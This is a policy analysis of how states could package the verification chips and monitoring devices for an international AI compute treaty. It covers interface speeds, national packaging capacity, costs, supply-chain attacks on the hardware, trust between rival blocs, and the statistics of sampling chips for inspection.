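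NVLink carries even more data over a few connections. Its current rate on Rubin is 3 terabytes per second, down from the 3.6 first announced. SemiAnalysis describes 36 links per accelerator, so each now averages about 330 gigabits per second in each direction. A flip chip has ample room for 36 links, and the hard part is building circuits fast enough to receive their data.

A verifier would learn the most from the HBM interface. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" underneath the HBM stacks. The chiplet could record the instructions sent to the accelerator and sample its memory, without relying on the accelerator's main die. With ordinary HBM4, it would need the most difficult packaging of any chip in the table.

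### Why sampling does not remove the need for a fast chip

A verifier rarely needs every bit, but the trusted chip can be slow only if another device receives the full stream first. A 100-gigabit link delivers a bit every 10 picoseconds even if the verifier keeps only one in a thousand, and some device has to recover the bits, find where each packet begins and decide which packets to keep. Hashing also requires a device that can receive data at full speed, because a hash depends on every bit it covers.

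In some places such a device already exists. When a chip reads HBM through PCIe, the accelerator's own memory controller keeps up with the memory, and the chip reads only the addresses it needs. In the interlock that Petrie and Aarne describe, the accelerator's traffic may pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, so only the buffer has to keep up with the traffic. In the Secure Gateway Device, the hash processor does this job. A power sensor is an exception because its circuit can average the signal before it is digitized.

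Adding a fast device changes which chip has to be trusted. Suppose a receiver packaged abroad passes one packet in a thousand to a chip that the verifier packaged at home. If the receiver selects the packets, it can leave out the incriminating ones. It would be safer if the receiver stored the traffic briefly and the trusted chip picked packets at random, but a compromised receiver could store false packets. To guard against this, the verifier could use an optical splitter to send the traffic to two receivers from different suppliers, and have the trusted chip compare the same random packets from each. A prover would then have to compromise both receivers in the same way.

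Another option is to split the stream without discarding any of it. A fast chip could spread a 100-gigabit stream over 100 wires at 1 gigabit per second each, which is about as many signals as the 3-millimetre die can accept. The die would need enough parallel circuits to hash the data, but its package could be simple. The splitting chip would not have to parse packets, so it could be much easier to inspect than a complete network tap. It could still alter bits, and a verifier that bought it from a foreign plant would need a second one to check it against.

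Storing traffic also uses up connections. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the active warden holds packets for 10 milliseconds. At 100 gigabits per second, that requires 125 megabytes of memory, far more than a small die can hold, so the device would need separate memory chips. Writing the data and reading it back would take 200 gigabits per second of bandwidth, roughly the theoretical maximum of a standard 64-bit DDR4 memory channel. That channel alone needs more than 100 signal connections.

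These workarounds suit the network better than the accelerator's memory (HBM), because a splitter can give each party its own copy of the traffic on a fibre. The device that receives the full HBM stream has to be inside the accelerator's package. A small chip packaged at home and placed outside the accelerator's package could choose which addresses to sample and sign the results, but its owner would still depend on whoever packaged the accelerator.

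## Which countries can assemble which packages

Almost any state could package a verification chip that needs only wire bonds. Plants across Asia, the United States and Europe already do this, and India opened at least four in 2026. A state with no chip industry could probably set up a small line for $5 million to $10 million. Flip-chip packaging is harder to start from nothing, mainly because few suppliers make the substrates. Very few places can do advanced packaging for AI accelerators, and TSMC's plants in Taiwan do most of it.

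### Where ordinary chips get packaged

There are few official figures on assembly. OECD's *The chip landscape*, for example, covers only the factories that make wafers. The most useful breakdown by country is in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA. The second column below gives the report's figures for each country's share in 2022, which combine assembly with testing and cover every kind of package. The other columns are rough judgements based on the plants that companies operate or have announced.

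| Place | Share of assembly and test capacity, 2022 | Wire bonding | Flip chip | Advanced packaging for processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30% | Large | Large | In production, scale uncertain |
| Taiwan | 27% | Large | Large | Largest in the world |
| South Korea | 9% | Large | Large | In production |
| Japan | 6% | Large | Moderate | Small |
| European Union | 4% | Moderate | Small | Very little |
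| United States | 3% | Small | Moderate | Intel in production, Amkor building |
| Malaysia | Largest part of Southeast Asia's 20% | Large | Large | Growing |
| Philippines | Part of the same 20% | Large | Moderate | Very little |
| Vietnam | Under 1% | Growing | Growing | Very little |
| India | Very small | New plants since 2026 | Planned | Planned |

A country's small share of packaging is not evidence that it would find wire bonding difficult. BCG and SIA put conventional packaging at $51 billion of a $95 billion market and say it is concentrated in developing countries because it takes a lot of labour and earns low margins. Rich countries mostly gave it up because of those margins, which would matter little to a state that wanted a few million chips for a treaty.

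More recent counts of plants show a similar pattern. SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026) lists more than 820 assembly and test plants worldwide, up from 750 a year earlier, although some of the increase may come from better coverage. Outside assembly companies (OSATs) have more than 150 plants in China, 130 in Taiwan and 60 in Southeast Asia. Chipmakers also run their own plants, including more than 50 in Southeast Asia, about 45 in China and nearly 20 in the Americas. The electronics news site Evertiq reported that more than 100 of the 475 plants in an older edition offered leadframe chip-scale packages, which include the QFN package common in security chips.

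Z2Data's *Which Countries Does the World Rely On for Chip Assembly & Packaging?* gives Malaysia 13% of the market and the Philippines 10%. Together these exceed the 20% that BCG and SIA give for all of Southeast Asia, so the two sources probably measure different things. Z2Data, which sells supply-chain software, also counts part numbers by country of assembly. By that count, the leading countries for microcontrollers are Taiwan, Thailand, China, the Philippines and Malaysia. Microcontrollers are small self-contained processors, and perhaps the closest commercial relatives of a simple verification chip. No European country is in the top five for any of the ten chip types Z2Data covers.

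In Europe, STMicroelectronics packages chips in Malta, Infineon in Germany, and Amkor in Portugal. Intel planned a large plant in Poland but cancelled it in 2025. Vietnam is adding capacity, and BCG and SIA forecast that it will have 9% of the world total by 2032. Amkor alone is investing $1.6 billion there.

### Wire-bond lines in the United States

The United States has only 3% of world packaging capacity, but that is plenty for a treaty. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* concluded in 2023 that the country had enough capacity for legacy packages, and counted 25 OSATs there. If American plants packaged 0.1% of the 115 billion logic chips that TechInsights forecasts for 2026, that would be 115 million chips.

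Some American lines already work under defence security rules. In 2023 the Defense Department had 83 accredited "trusted suppliers", including designers and foundries as well as packagers. One of them, Qorvo, designs, makes and packages radar and communications chips in the United States. Evertiq reported some years ago that a Plexus plant in Nampa, Idaho, was accredited for packaging and assembly. Rochester Electronics, which keeps discontinued chips in production, packages them in Newburyport, Massachusetts.

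Output figures for defence packaging lines are hard to find. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* describes defence packaging as low in volume and high in cost, which also roughly describes the packaging a treaty would need. The lines' operators are used to small batches and to customers who want to know who handled each part.

### Who owns the plants

A packaging plant's owner is often based in a different country from the plant. In 2024, the Taiwanese company ASE had 44.6% of the combined revenue of the ten largest outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), according to TrendForce figures in LaPedus's *ASE, Amkor Top OSAT Rankings But China Gains Ground*. Four Chinese-owned companies (JCET, Tongfu, HT-Tech and WiseRoad) together had 28.5%, and the American company Amkor had 15.2%. By 2025, five of the top ten were Chinese, according to Li's *China claims five places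 in 2025 global OSAT top 10*.

These rankings go by owner. In 2023 Amkor was the best-known American OSAT but had no plants in the United States. It has had a site in Gwangju, South Korea, since the 1990s, and Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) reports that it is expanding there to package AI chips. UTAC is based in Singapore but belongs to the Chinese investment firm Wise Road Capital, which LaPedus says has considered selling it.

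For a treaty, a plant's location probably matters more than its ownership. A government can post guards at any plant on its own soil or take it over, whoever owns it. But the owner hires the engineers, sets up the machines and decides whether to keep investing, so a foreign-owned plant is still a weaker kind of home assembly than a domestically owned one.

The Nexperia dispute shows how much power a country can gain from having packaging plants on its territory. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. It makes many of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to China for packaging. When the Dutch government intervened in the company in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers on several continents soon warned of shortages. Europe could have packaged such chips itself, but it had no spare production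 lines ready.

### Flip chip

A flip-chip line needs bumped wafers and finely wired substrates, which a leadframe line does not. Many plants in East and Southeast Asia have both, because phone and computer makers use flip-chip processors in very large numbers. Intel, for instance, assembles its processors in Malaysia and Vietnam. In North America, IBM has a large flip-chip plant in Bromont, Quebec.

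Substrates are the weak point for many countries. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* reports that the United States had no domestic supplier of packaging substrates in 2023. BCG and SIA mention that the company Calumet was setting up a 60,000-square-foot substrate plant in Michigan. But the finest substrates rely on an insulating film that comes almost entirely from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

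A state that needed only a small number of chips could avoid the bumping equipment. A wire bonder can melt a ball of gold onto each pad and break off the wire, leaving a "stud bump" that works much like a solder bump. If a fast network chip needed 3,000 bumps and the machine placed 17 a second, each die would take about three minutes. Running continuously, one machine could bump all the chips needed for edge taps worldwide, roughly 11,000 based on Cankaya's figures, in a little over three weeks. The dies would need pads designed for stud bumps, and the state would still have to buy the substrates.

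### Advanced packaging: what is running and what is planned

In *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, written for the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 18 interposers of 2,700 square millimetres, so that capacity would be enough for more than two million large packages a month. TSMC still could not meet demand and was passing more of the work to ASE. As of March 2026, ASE was mainly testing wafers and mounting finished interposer assemblies on substrates, but Zeng expected it to take on the full packaging process later.

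Intel and Samsung are the main alternatives already in production outside China. Intel has run an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico since 2024, and Samsung offers interposer packaging in South Korea. SK hynix stacks HBM in South Korea and has announced a roughly $4 billion plant in Indiana. BCG and SIA listed a Samsung packaging plant in Texas among the projects planned in 2024.

Amkor's campus in Arizona is the largest American project, and it has grown quickly on paper:

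- In 2024 the plan was for a $2 billion plant to package chips that TSMC made nearby for Apple.
- Amkor broke ground on the campus in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). It then expected production to begin in early 2028.
- In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement on American packaging, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports. It sets terms for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026).
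- In July Nvidia committed a $1.5 billion prepayment to expand the site, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*.
- In September Amkor raised the planned investment to about $12 billion and the planned cleanroom area from 33,000 to 93,000 square metres.

With this much money committed, the campus will very likely open. But a treaty signed in 2027 could not count on it.

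Chinese capacity is harder to judge. JCET announced in 2023 that its multi-die process, XDFOI, was in volume production. Tongfu has packaged AMD's chips for years, and *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* names it among AMD's partners for technologies such as 2.5D packaging. HT-Tech mass-produces simpler packages and was still investing in high-end development in 2024, according to LaPedus. None of this shows how many accelerators China could package in a year, which also depends on how much HBM it can obtain.

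DIGITIMES (2026) describes advanced packaging spreading from one centre to several, with Malaysia taking some of the overflow from Taiwan. This spread would help the United States and its allies most. The two most likely rivals in a treaty might both be able to package accelerators at home within a few years, but most other parties would not be able to.

### Export controls

Export controls fall mostly on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on sensitive goods, does not specifically list ordinary wire bonders. Most states can buy them, except those under broad sanctions. For example, the United States and the European Union have restricted sales of chip-assembly machines to Russia since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

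In January 2025, after reports that TSMC had unknowingly made AI dies for Huawei, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule aimed at packaging companies. It requires foundries to presume that a logic die made at roughly 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. One way to overturn the presumption is for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule doesn't cover verification chips made at mature nodes, but a state that ordered 16-nanometre dies for a fast network tap and wanted to package them itself might find that its plant was not on the approved list.

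The United States also restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. The restriction limits how many accelerators Chinese plants can finish, however skilled they are at packaging, but it doesn't affect a chip with a leadframe and 40 wires, which uses no HBM.

A treaty could exempt verification chips and the machines that package them from export controls. The quantities are small, and the exporting states would presumably want the treaty to work.

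### What a home line still imports

Hardly any country makes everything a packaging line uses. According to BCG and SIA, plants worldwide spend $24 billion a year on packaging materials, about half of it on substrates and leadframes, and most leading suppliers of chip materials are Japanese, American or European. China has domestic suppliers for most of these things, though not always the best ones. American companies had only about 10% of the market for semiconductor materials in 2023.

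Some imports could damage or compromise a chip, while others could only hold up production.

| Import | Main suppliers | What a hostile supplier could do | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire bonders | Kulicke & Soffa, ASMPT (Singapore) | Make weak joints, or stop the machine | Pull tests, X-rays, no network connection |
| Saws and grinders | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Crack dies, or stop the machine | Inspection, a spare machine |
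| Leadframes | Mitsui High-tec (Japan), Chang Wah (Taiwan), Haesung DS (South Korea) | Little except withhold supply | Stockpile |
| Bonding wire | Heraeus (Germany), Tanaka (Japan), MK Electron (South Korea) | Supply impure wire that fails early | Chemical analysis, stockpile |
| Moulding compound | Sumitomo Bakelite, Resonac (Japan) | Add something that corrodes the chip | Ageing tests, a second supplier |
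| Organic substrates | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria) | Alter the wiring or hide a component | X-rays, electrical tests, a second supplier |
| Testers | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (United States) | Pass bad chips, or copy secret keys | A second tester, no network connection |

A leadframe is the safest of these imports because a circuit can't be hidden inside it. An organic substrate is the most worrying because its maker could embed silicon in it, as Intel does with its EMIB bridges. A state that assembled flip chips at home on foreign substrates would have to inspect them carefully, which is another reason to prefer leadframe packages where the data rate allows them.

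Moulding compound can make chips fail even when nobody intends it. Around 2000, Sumitomo Bakelite sold a compound that contained red phosphorus as a flame retardant. It caused short circuits between the leads of some chips, including ones in Fujitsu disk drives, which passed their tests and then failed in use. A saboteur could try to cause the same failures. This would be serious because the verification system would break down, but the compound could not make a chip sign false data.

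Wire bonders raise a different concern because they run software. A Kulicke & Soffa model described in DirectIndustry's *Automatic wire bonder RAPID™* monitors its process in real time and keeps data for tracing each part. These records would help a state find bad joints. But if the machine is connected to its maker for remote support, it could leak the records or the maker could switch it off, so it would be safer to keep bonders offline when packaging chips for a treaty.

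A supplier's government can also stop shipments. BCG and SIA note that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute, although both countries are American allies. Stockpiles would protect a treaty line from most such interruptions. Two million chips with 40 two-millimetre wires each would need 160 kilometres of wire, which would weigh less than half a kilogram if it were copper 20 micrometres thick. The moulding compound might weigh 100 or 200 kilograms, but it needs cold storage and usually keeps for only about a year, so the state would have to keep buying fresh supplies.

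### How many chips one machine can make

Suppose a verification chip has 40 wires and a bonder takes 0.05 seconds to attach each one. The machine would need two seconds per chip, and a million chips would take about 23 days of continuous running.

That speed is slightly optimistic. University of Waterloo's *Automatic Wire Bonders* lists a machine that bonds up to 17 wires a second, or about 0.06 seconds per wire, so the job would take 27 days. ASMPT's *AB550* lists a rate of nine wires a second, which would take 51 days. The real time would be longer because these rates leave out loading and maintenance. Even so, a bonder that averaged half of the Waterloo machine's top speed over a year would make about 6.7 million chips.

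At that average rate, three bonders would need nine months to make one chip for each of Cankaya's 15 million H100 equivalents. The Waterloo machine belongs to a university laboratory in Canada, so this kind of equipment also exists outside the chip industry.

### What a small line would cost

Commercial plants are much larger than a treaty would need. Suchi Semicon's plant in Surat, India, cost about 8.68 billion rupees and can package 1.033 billion chips a year in types that include QFN, according to webindia123's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurates commercial production at State-of-the-Art OSAT plant* (2026). The cost is about $91 million at the exchange rate implied by Hsiao's *India advances semiconductor ambitions as Visakhapatnam OSAT plant anchors South India packaging* (2026), or about nine cents per chip of yearly capacity. At full capacity, the plant could package a million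 chips in under nine hours.

Plants for more complicated packages cost much more per chip of capacity. The ASIP plant that Hsiao describes will make chips for uses such as AI and data centres. Evertiq's *ASIP breaks ground on $260 million OSAT facility in India* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 96 million chips a year. The plant therefore costs about $2.70 per chip of yearly capacity, 30 times as much as Suchi's.

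A line that packages a few million simple chips a year needs perhaps a dozen main machines. At typical prices for new equipment, a grinder and a saw might cost roughly $1 million to $1.5 million, a die bonder and three wire bonders up to $1 million, and the machines for moulding, marking and cutting the strips apart about $1 million. Inspection equipment might cost $500,000, and a tester and its handling machine between $500,000 and $2 million. A small cleanroom would bring the total to roughly $5 million to $10 million. Second-hand machines would be cheaper, while a state that wanted spares of everything might spend $20 million.

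Getting the line to work reliably would take longer than buying it. A standard JEDEC qualification includes running 77 chips from each of three batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, with no failures allowed. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 231 would pass is 0.99²³¹, or about 10%. Other tests heat and cool the packages repeatedly or expose them to humidity. If a batch fails, the plant has to find the fault and start again.

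The schedule of CG Semi, another Indian company, gives a rough idea of how long the whole process takes. The Indian government approved its plant in Gujarat in February 2024. The company opened a pilot line 18 months later, in August 2025, and began commercial production after another ten months, in July 2026. The plant is much bigger than a treaty line would be. *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026) puts its cost at about $870 million over five years and its initial capacity at 200 million chips a year. A small line in an existing building, with experienced staff, might take a year to 18 months in all.

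Experienced staff may be the hardest thing to find, so a state could build a packaging line at home and still have foreigners setting up the machines. CG Semi brought in more than 75 engineers from the Philippines, South Korea, the United States and Malaysia and sent new workers to Malaysia for training, according to *Engineers from 4 countries & India’s young workforce help launch CG Semi’s* (2026). CG Semi also has Japanese and Thai partners. Suchi works with the Japanese chipmaker ROHM, and Tata Electronics has turned to a Japanese component maker for help with its plant in Assam, according to Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Enomoto sign MoU to boost chip packaging in India* (2026).

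Test capacity can also lag behind assembly. Thomas (2026), in *India's semiconductor expansion faces testing capacity risks as OSAT investments advance*, warns that India is building assembly plants faster than test capacity, which could prolong its reliance on facilities abroad. A packaging line for verification chips would need its own tester from the start, or the state would have to send the chips abroad for testing after packaging them at home.

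### States with no assembly industry

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are both building large AI data centres, are the clearest examples of states that might matter to an AI treaty but have no established packaging industry. Australia is in a similar position on packaging. The United Kingdom has only small specialist assemblers, though these might be enough.

A state like the Emirates could easily afford a small packaging line. If it hosted 500,000 accelerators and wanted one 40-wire chip for each, a single fast bonder could do the wiring in two weeks. Without other work, the line would then sit idle for the rest of the year, and its operators would lose practice and its machines would drift out of adjustment. The state could keep the line busy with chips for bank cards, passports or military radios, which governments also have reasons to package at home.

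A state could also rent time on an ally's packaging line, bring its own dies and send its own people to watch the work. A week or two might be enough for wire-bonded chips. For the few thousand flip chips in its fast network taps, renting would probably make more sense than building a line, since the ally would already have the substrates and experienced staff.

States under sanctions would have the most trouble. North Korea and Iran cannot legally buy new bonders or testers from most of the main suppliers, and their rivals might not want them to have a working packaging line. Russia has packaging plants but faces the same restrictions on new equipment. If any of these states joined a treaty, the other parties could license a small line only for verification chips, or accept that these states would rely on chips packaged by a country they trusted, perhaps China.

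## Whose trust home assembly earns

A state that packages a verification chip at home knows who handled it in the plant, but its rival knows only that the state had sole access to it. Home assembly therefore increases the state's own trust in the chip but not its rival's, and it may make the rival more suspicious.

How much the rival's suspicion matters depends on who relies on the chip. A treaty could let each verifier build its own devices and install them in the prover's data centres. It could instead have two blocs each supply a processor and require the processors' outputs to match, or have everyone rely on one shared design. Home assembly helps in the first two cases. In the third, it mainly increases the number of plants inspectors have to watch.

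### What packaging at home prevents

Even the state that owns the plant gets only partial protection.

| Attack | Where it happens | Does packaging at home prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a different die in the package | Packaging plant | Yes, if the right dies arrive |
| Hiding an extra die or component in the package | Packaging plant | Yes, apart from anything hidden in an imported substrate |
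| Copying secret keys | Test or key-loading site | Yes, if the state also tests the chips and loads the keys |
| Hiding a malicious function in the design | Design house, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks | No |
| Altering the masks or the dopants | Mask shop or foundry | No |
| Swapping wafers in transit | Between foundry and plant | No, but guards and certificates help |
| Replacing or altering the finished device | Data centre | No |

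The certificates would work best if they began with the state's own key. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Katsioulas describes a chain in which the chip's buyer tells the foundry to issue a certificate for each wafer under the buyer's authority.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a way to compare the attacks that remain. It scores the severity of a threat from 0 to 10, first with every relevant party colluding and then with one party removed at a time. For hardware trojans, those parties are the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines circuit blocks from different suppliers. The score is 10 when all three collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. A dishonest designer is the greater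 danger because someone who knows the circuit well can choose a trigger so rare that tests will miss it. The scores only rank severity, so the size of the gaps between them means little.

In this scheme the manufacturer both fabricates and packages the chip, but Rekhi and colleagues hold that a trojan circuit can enter the chip only before packaging. If so, packaging the chip at home would not reduce the trojan threat. They do treat testing as critical, because a compromised test site could release chips that nobody had really checked. In a separate example about stolen designs, they also emphasize the step of loading the keys. A state might gain more from testing its chips and loading their keys at home than from attaching the wires there.

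The survey by Ilhan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Cankaya and colleagues take three examples of attacks from it: malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, altered dopants, and die substitution. Home packaging addresses only die substitution. Ilhan and colleagues propose adding neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing their secrets. A state that built a plant to keep outsiders away from its chips might not welcome inspectors from such an authority.

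Altered dopants can also make keys less secure. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 how a foundry could weaken a random-number generator of Intel's design so that its output had 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128 but still passed standard tests. Thirty-two bits allow about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. A chip with this flaw would create guessable keys however securely its owner had packaged it. The owner could avoid this particular attack by generating the keys on other equipment and loading them into the chip. The attack needs no extra hardware, which weakens NIST's argument that manufacturers' trojans are easier to find because they do.

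Attacks at the foundry are hard to keep secret, however. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues in an interview that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. Such a change goes through several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A government could perhaps order everyone to keep quiet, but any of them could still blow the whistle. A small national packaging line might employ only a few dozen people, all vetted by the same government, which would make the line harder for a foreign spy to infiltrate but easier for its own government to misuse.

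### Devices built by the verifier

Suppose the United States built the devices that monitor Chinese data centres, and China built the ones that monitor American ones. Each country would depend on its own devices to report accurately, so it would have to trust whoever packaged the chips inside them. Home assembly helps because each country would control the plant it needs to trust.

China would have a different worry about the American devices. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring equipment could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and an American defence plant would have every opportunity to add them. A commercial plant in Malaysia might look less threatening, but American intelligence could have infiltrated that too, and China would probably take the same precautions either way. If so, a verifier that assembles its devices at home loses little of its rival's trust, because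 the rival would have had little trust in them anyway.

The precautions mostly restrict what the device can do. In Cankaya's scheme, the prover uses the optical splitters and hash checks described earlier to see everything a tap sends out. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping the devices off the internet, which makes it harder for the devices to leak secrets and for the verifier to send a signal that triggers harmful behavior in many of them at once.

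A dishonest device can still leak one bit of information by failing on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating. At one bit per fault, a device would need about eight trillion faults to leak a one-terabyte model, so this method could leak only a very short secret, such as a cryptographic key.

The prover could also take some of the devices apart. If the verifier delivered 1,100 devices for 1,000 positions, the prover could dismantle 100 at random and install the rest. If 20 of the 1,100 contained something they should not, the prover would have about an 85% chance of dismantling at least one of them. The verifier would cancel the keys in the dismantled devices, but the prover would still have 100 samples to practise attacks on. Cankaya points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the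 attacks that have proved reliable.

This arrangement suits devices that measure or record much better than devices that control. A guarantee processor could stop an accelerator from working, while a tap connected through an optical splitter cannot interrupt the traffic. Aarne and Petrie consider a scheme in which each bloc makes protective hardware for the other's chips. They find it promising for tamper-proof enclosures, since each side would want to build one that the other could not open. They think it would probably not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict its rival's accelerators.

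Home assembly also does not protect a device after it leaves home. The verifier's chip will spend years in a building that the prover owns, where the verifier will have to rely on guards, cameras and tamper-evident cases to protect it.

### One processor from each bloc

Neither side has sole control over the paired processors that Aarne and Petrie describe, because the device locks if their outputs differ. For example, an American processor could not approve something that the Chinese one rejected. Each bloc has to trust only the plant that packaged its own processor, so both could package at home without satisfying each other about how they did it.

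Aarne and Petrie think the design works best with two blocs, each with members that trust one another. Each bloc would then need only one packaging line, rather than one in every member country. If five states each insisted on having their own processor, the device would need five processors, and any one of them could lock it.

The power to lock the device is a rival's main reason to worry. A bloc could disable the other's accelerators by making its own processors return wrong answers, and home assembly would make this convenient to arrange. Innocent faults would also make a few deliberate ones hard to recognise. If a treaty used a million pairs, and each processor gave a wrong output once every ten million hours on average, the two million processors would produce about 1,750 mismatches a year, or nearly five a day.

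Cankaya describes this as an attribution problem, because it is not clear from a mismatch alone whether an attack, a bug or a cosmic ray caused it. Detection deters less if a cheater can blame malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice. For paired processors, a treaty could also let the accelerator keep running briefly after a mismatch while someone fits a spare from each bloc.

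The two processors must also fail independently. Cankaya wants redundant devices to have separate supply chains and to share as little code and architecture as possible. If both blocs bought identical dies from TSMC and packaged them in their own plants, both might feel reassured, but one alteration at the foundry would compromise both processors. At 28 nanometres they could use different foundries, since China's SMIC and the American company GlobalFoundries can both make such dies. A mistake in the shared specification would be harder to avoid, because both processors would reproduce it.

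A circuit also has to compare the two processors' outputs. It has to come after both processors, because if they sat in a row, the last one could change the output after the other had checked it. The circuit would sit inside the enclosure that both blocs have to trust, so neither bloc could make it at home and expect the other to accept it without an inspection. It could be very simple, though, perhaps a few dozen logic gates for each wire.

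### One design that everyone relies on

With a shared design, every party depends on every chip, so every party has to trust every plant that packages them. Home assembly creates a conflict of interest because, if each state packaged the chips for its own data centres, the prover would be packaging the chips meant to detect its cheating. A foreign plant might be careless or corrupt, but it would have less reason to help that prover cheat.

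Aarne and Petrie propose strict oversight of production instead, including cameras, observers and independent testing. The overseers could also lock manufacturing machines to the agreed design, so that changing it would require authorisation from an international body's representative. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites, to stop a dishonest maker from steering altered chips to a friendly tester. They would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. Each customer would receive a random selection of finished devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

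Inspectors would sample about one finished device in 1,000. They would feed each one unexpected inputs, check that it disabled itself when someone tampered with it, and image its chip to compare the circuits with the design. Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole procedure and pay outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. They expect even an imperfect version to make production harder to attack than other parts of the system. Their view is plausible because an attacker would have to get past several separate checks, but nobody has tried the procedure yet.

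Much of this would be hard to combine with national packaging lines. Random distribution would send each state chips packaged by its rivals, which home assembly was meant to avoid. Aarne and Petrie also want background checks to find staff with ties to intelligence agencies. An accredited defence plant, the kind a government would most naturally choose for its own chips, might well fail these checks.

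The number of observers needed also rises with the number of plants. Aarne and Petrie suggest having one person from each major bloc on site at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled takes about five full-time people, allowing for leave. Two blocs would need about ten people at each plant, or about 200 across 20 national lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible in under a year, but that rating covers fabrication plants, not small packaging lines in many countries.

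Short production runs would reduce the burden. At two seconds per chip, one wire bonder could wire 100,000 chips in a little over two days. If each run took a week, including moulding and testing, a travelling team of ten could watch all 20 lines in 20 weeks. Before each run, the team would have to check that nobody had modified the machines or stored materials since its last visit.

More plants also mean more chances for the oversight to fail. If each plant had a 2% chance of being secretly compromised despite the observers, the chance that at least one of 20 was compromised would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This assumes that the plants are equally well guarded and that failures are independent. In practice, some states would have much stronger reasons to cheat than others, so the risk would be concentrated in the plants that mattered most.

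### How many bad chips sampling would catch

Aarne and Petrie's sampling rate of one in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching at least one chip in a batch of 1,000 bad ones, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 bad chips, the chance is only about 10%.

The sampling rate *p* that gives 95% confidence of catching at least one of *n* bad chips satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. With 100 bad chips, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%.

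| Bad chips | Chance of catching at least one at a 0.1% sampling rate | Sampling rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |

If a treaty used two million chips, a 0.1% sample would be 2,000 chips and a 3% sample would be 60,000. The chips are cheap, but examining 60,000 of them in detail would be expensive.

These figures are also optimistic because they assume inspectors recognise every bad chip they pick. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one sampled device in ten, the effective sampling rate for any alteration that only imaging could reveal would fall to one in 10,000. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 such chips would drop from 63% to about 10%.

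A 10% chance of detection could still deter some cheating. Cankaya draws on a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party that wants to stay hidden will not cheat if the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 10%, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the expected gain. Repeated cheating is riskier, and a state that slipped in 100 bad chips a year for five years would face about a 39% chance of getting caught.

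If inspectors sample every line at the same rate, spreading production over many national lines does not change the chance of catching a given number of bad chips. One hundred bad chips are as hard to find among 100,000 as among two million. But a plant that alters a fixed share of its output is harder to catch if its line is smaller, because it makes fewer bad chips. For example, if a plant alters 1% of its chips and inspectors sample 0.1%, a single line making two million chips would produce 20,000 bad ones, and inspectors would almost certainly find one. If 20 equal lines made the two million and only one cheated, it would produce 1,000 bad chips, and inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding one. A line making only 10,000 chips would produce 100 bad ones, and the chance would be 10%.

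If inspectors set the sample size separately for each line, they would need to examine about 299 chips per line, almost regardless of how many it makes, to have a 95% chance of finding a bad chip when 1% are bad. The chance that all 299 are good would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. One shared plant would therefore need 299 detailed examinations, while 20 national lines would need nearly 6,000.

National packaging lines also let a cheater choose where its bad chips go. Suppose a state with a tenth of the world's monitored accelerators corrupted 100 chips at a shared plant. If the plant's chips were distributed at random, only about ten of the bad ones would end up in that state's data centres. If the state corrupted 100 chips on its own line instead, it could install all of them where it wanted.

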